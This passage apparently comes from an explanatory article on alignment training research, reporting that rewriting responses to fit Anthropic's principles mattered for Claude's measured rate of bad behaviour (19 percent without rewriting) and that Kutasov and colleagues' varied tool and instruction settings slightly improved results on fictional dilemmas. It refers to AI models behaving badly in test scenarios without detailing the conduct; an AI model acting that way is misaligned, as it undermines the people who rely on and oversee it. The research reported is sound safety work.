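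The comparison doesn't prove that variety alone made the difference, because the advice data also contained carefully revised responses. When Claude didn't rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent. The quality of the explanations was therefore at least as important as the unfamiliar setting.

Another experiment came closer to an edit that keeps the label. Kutasov and colleagues left the users' harmful requests unchanged but added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions. Including these versions in reinforcement learning produced a small but significant improvement on the fictional dilemmas, even though the training conversations never required the model to use a tool or act on its own.
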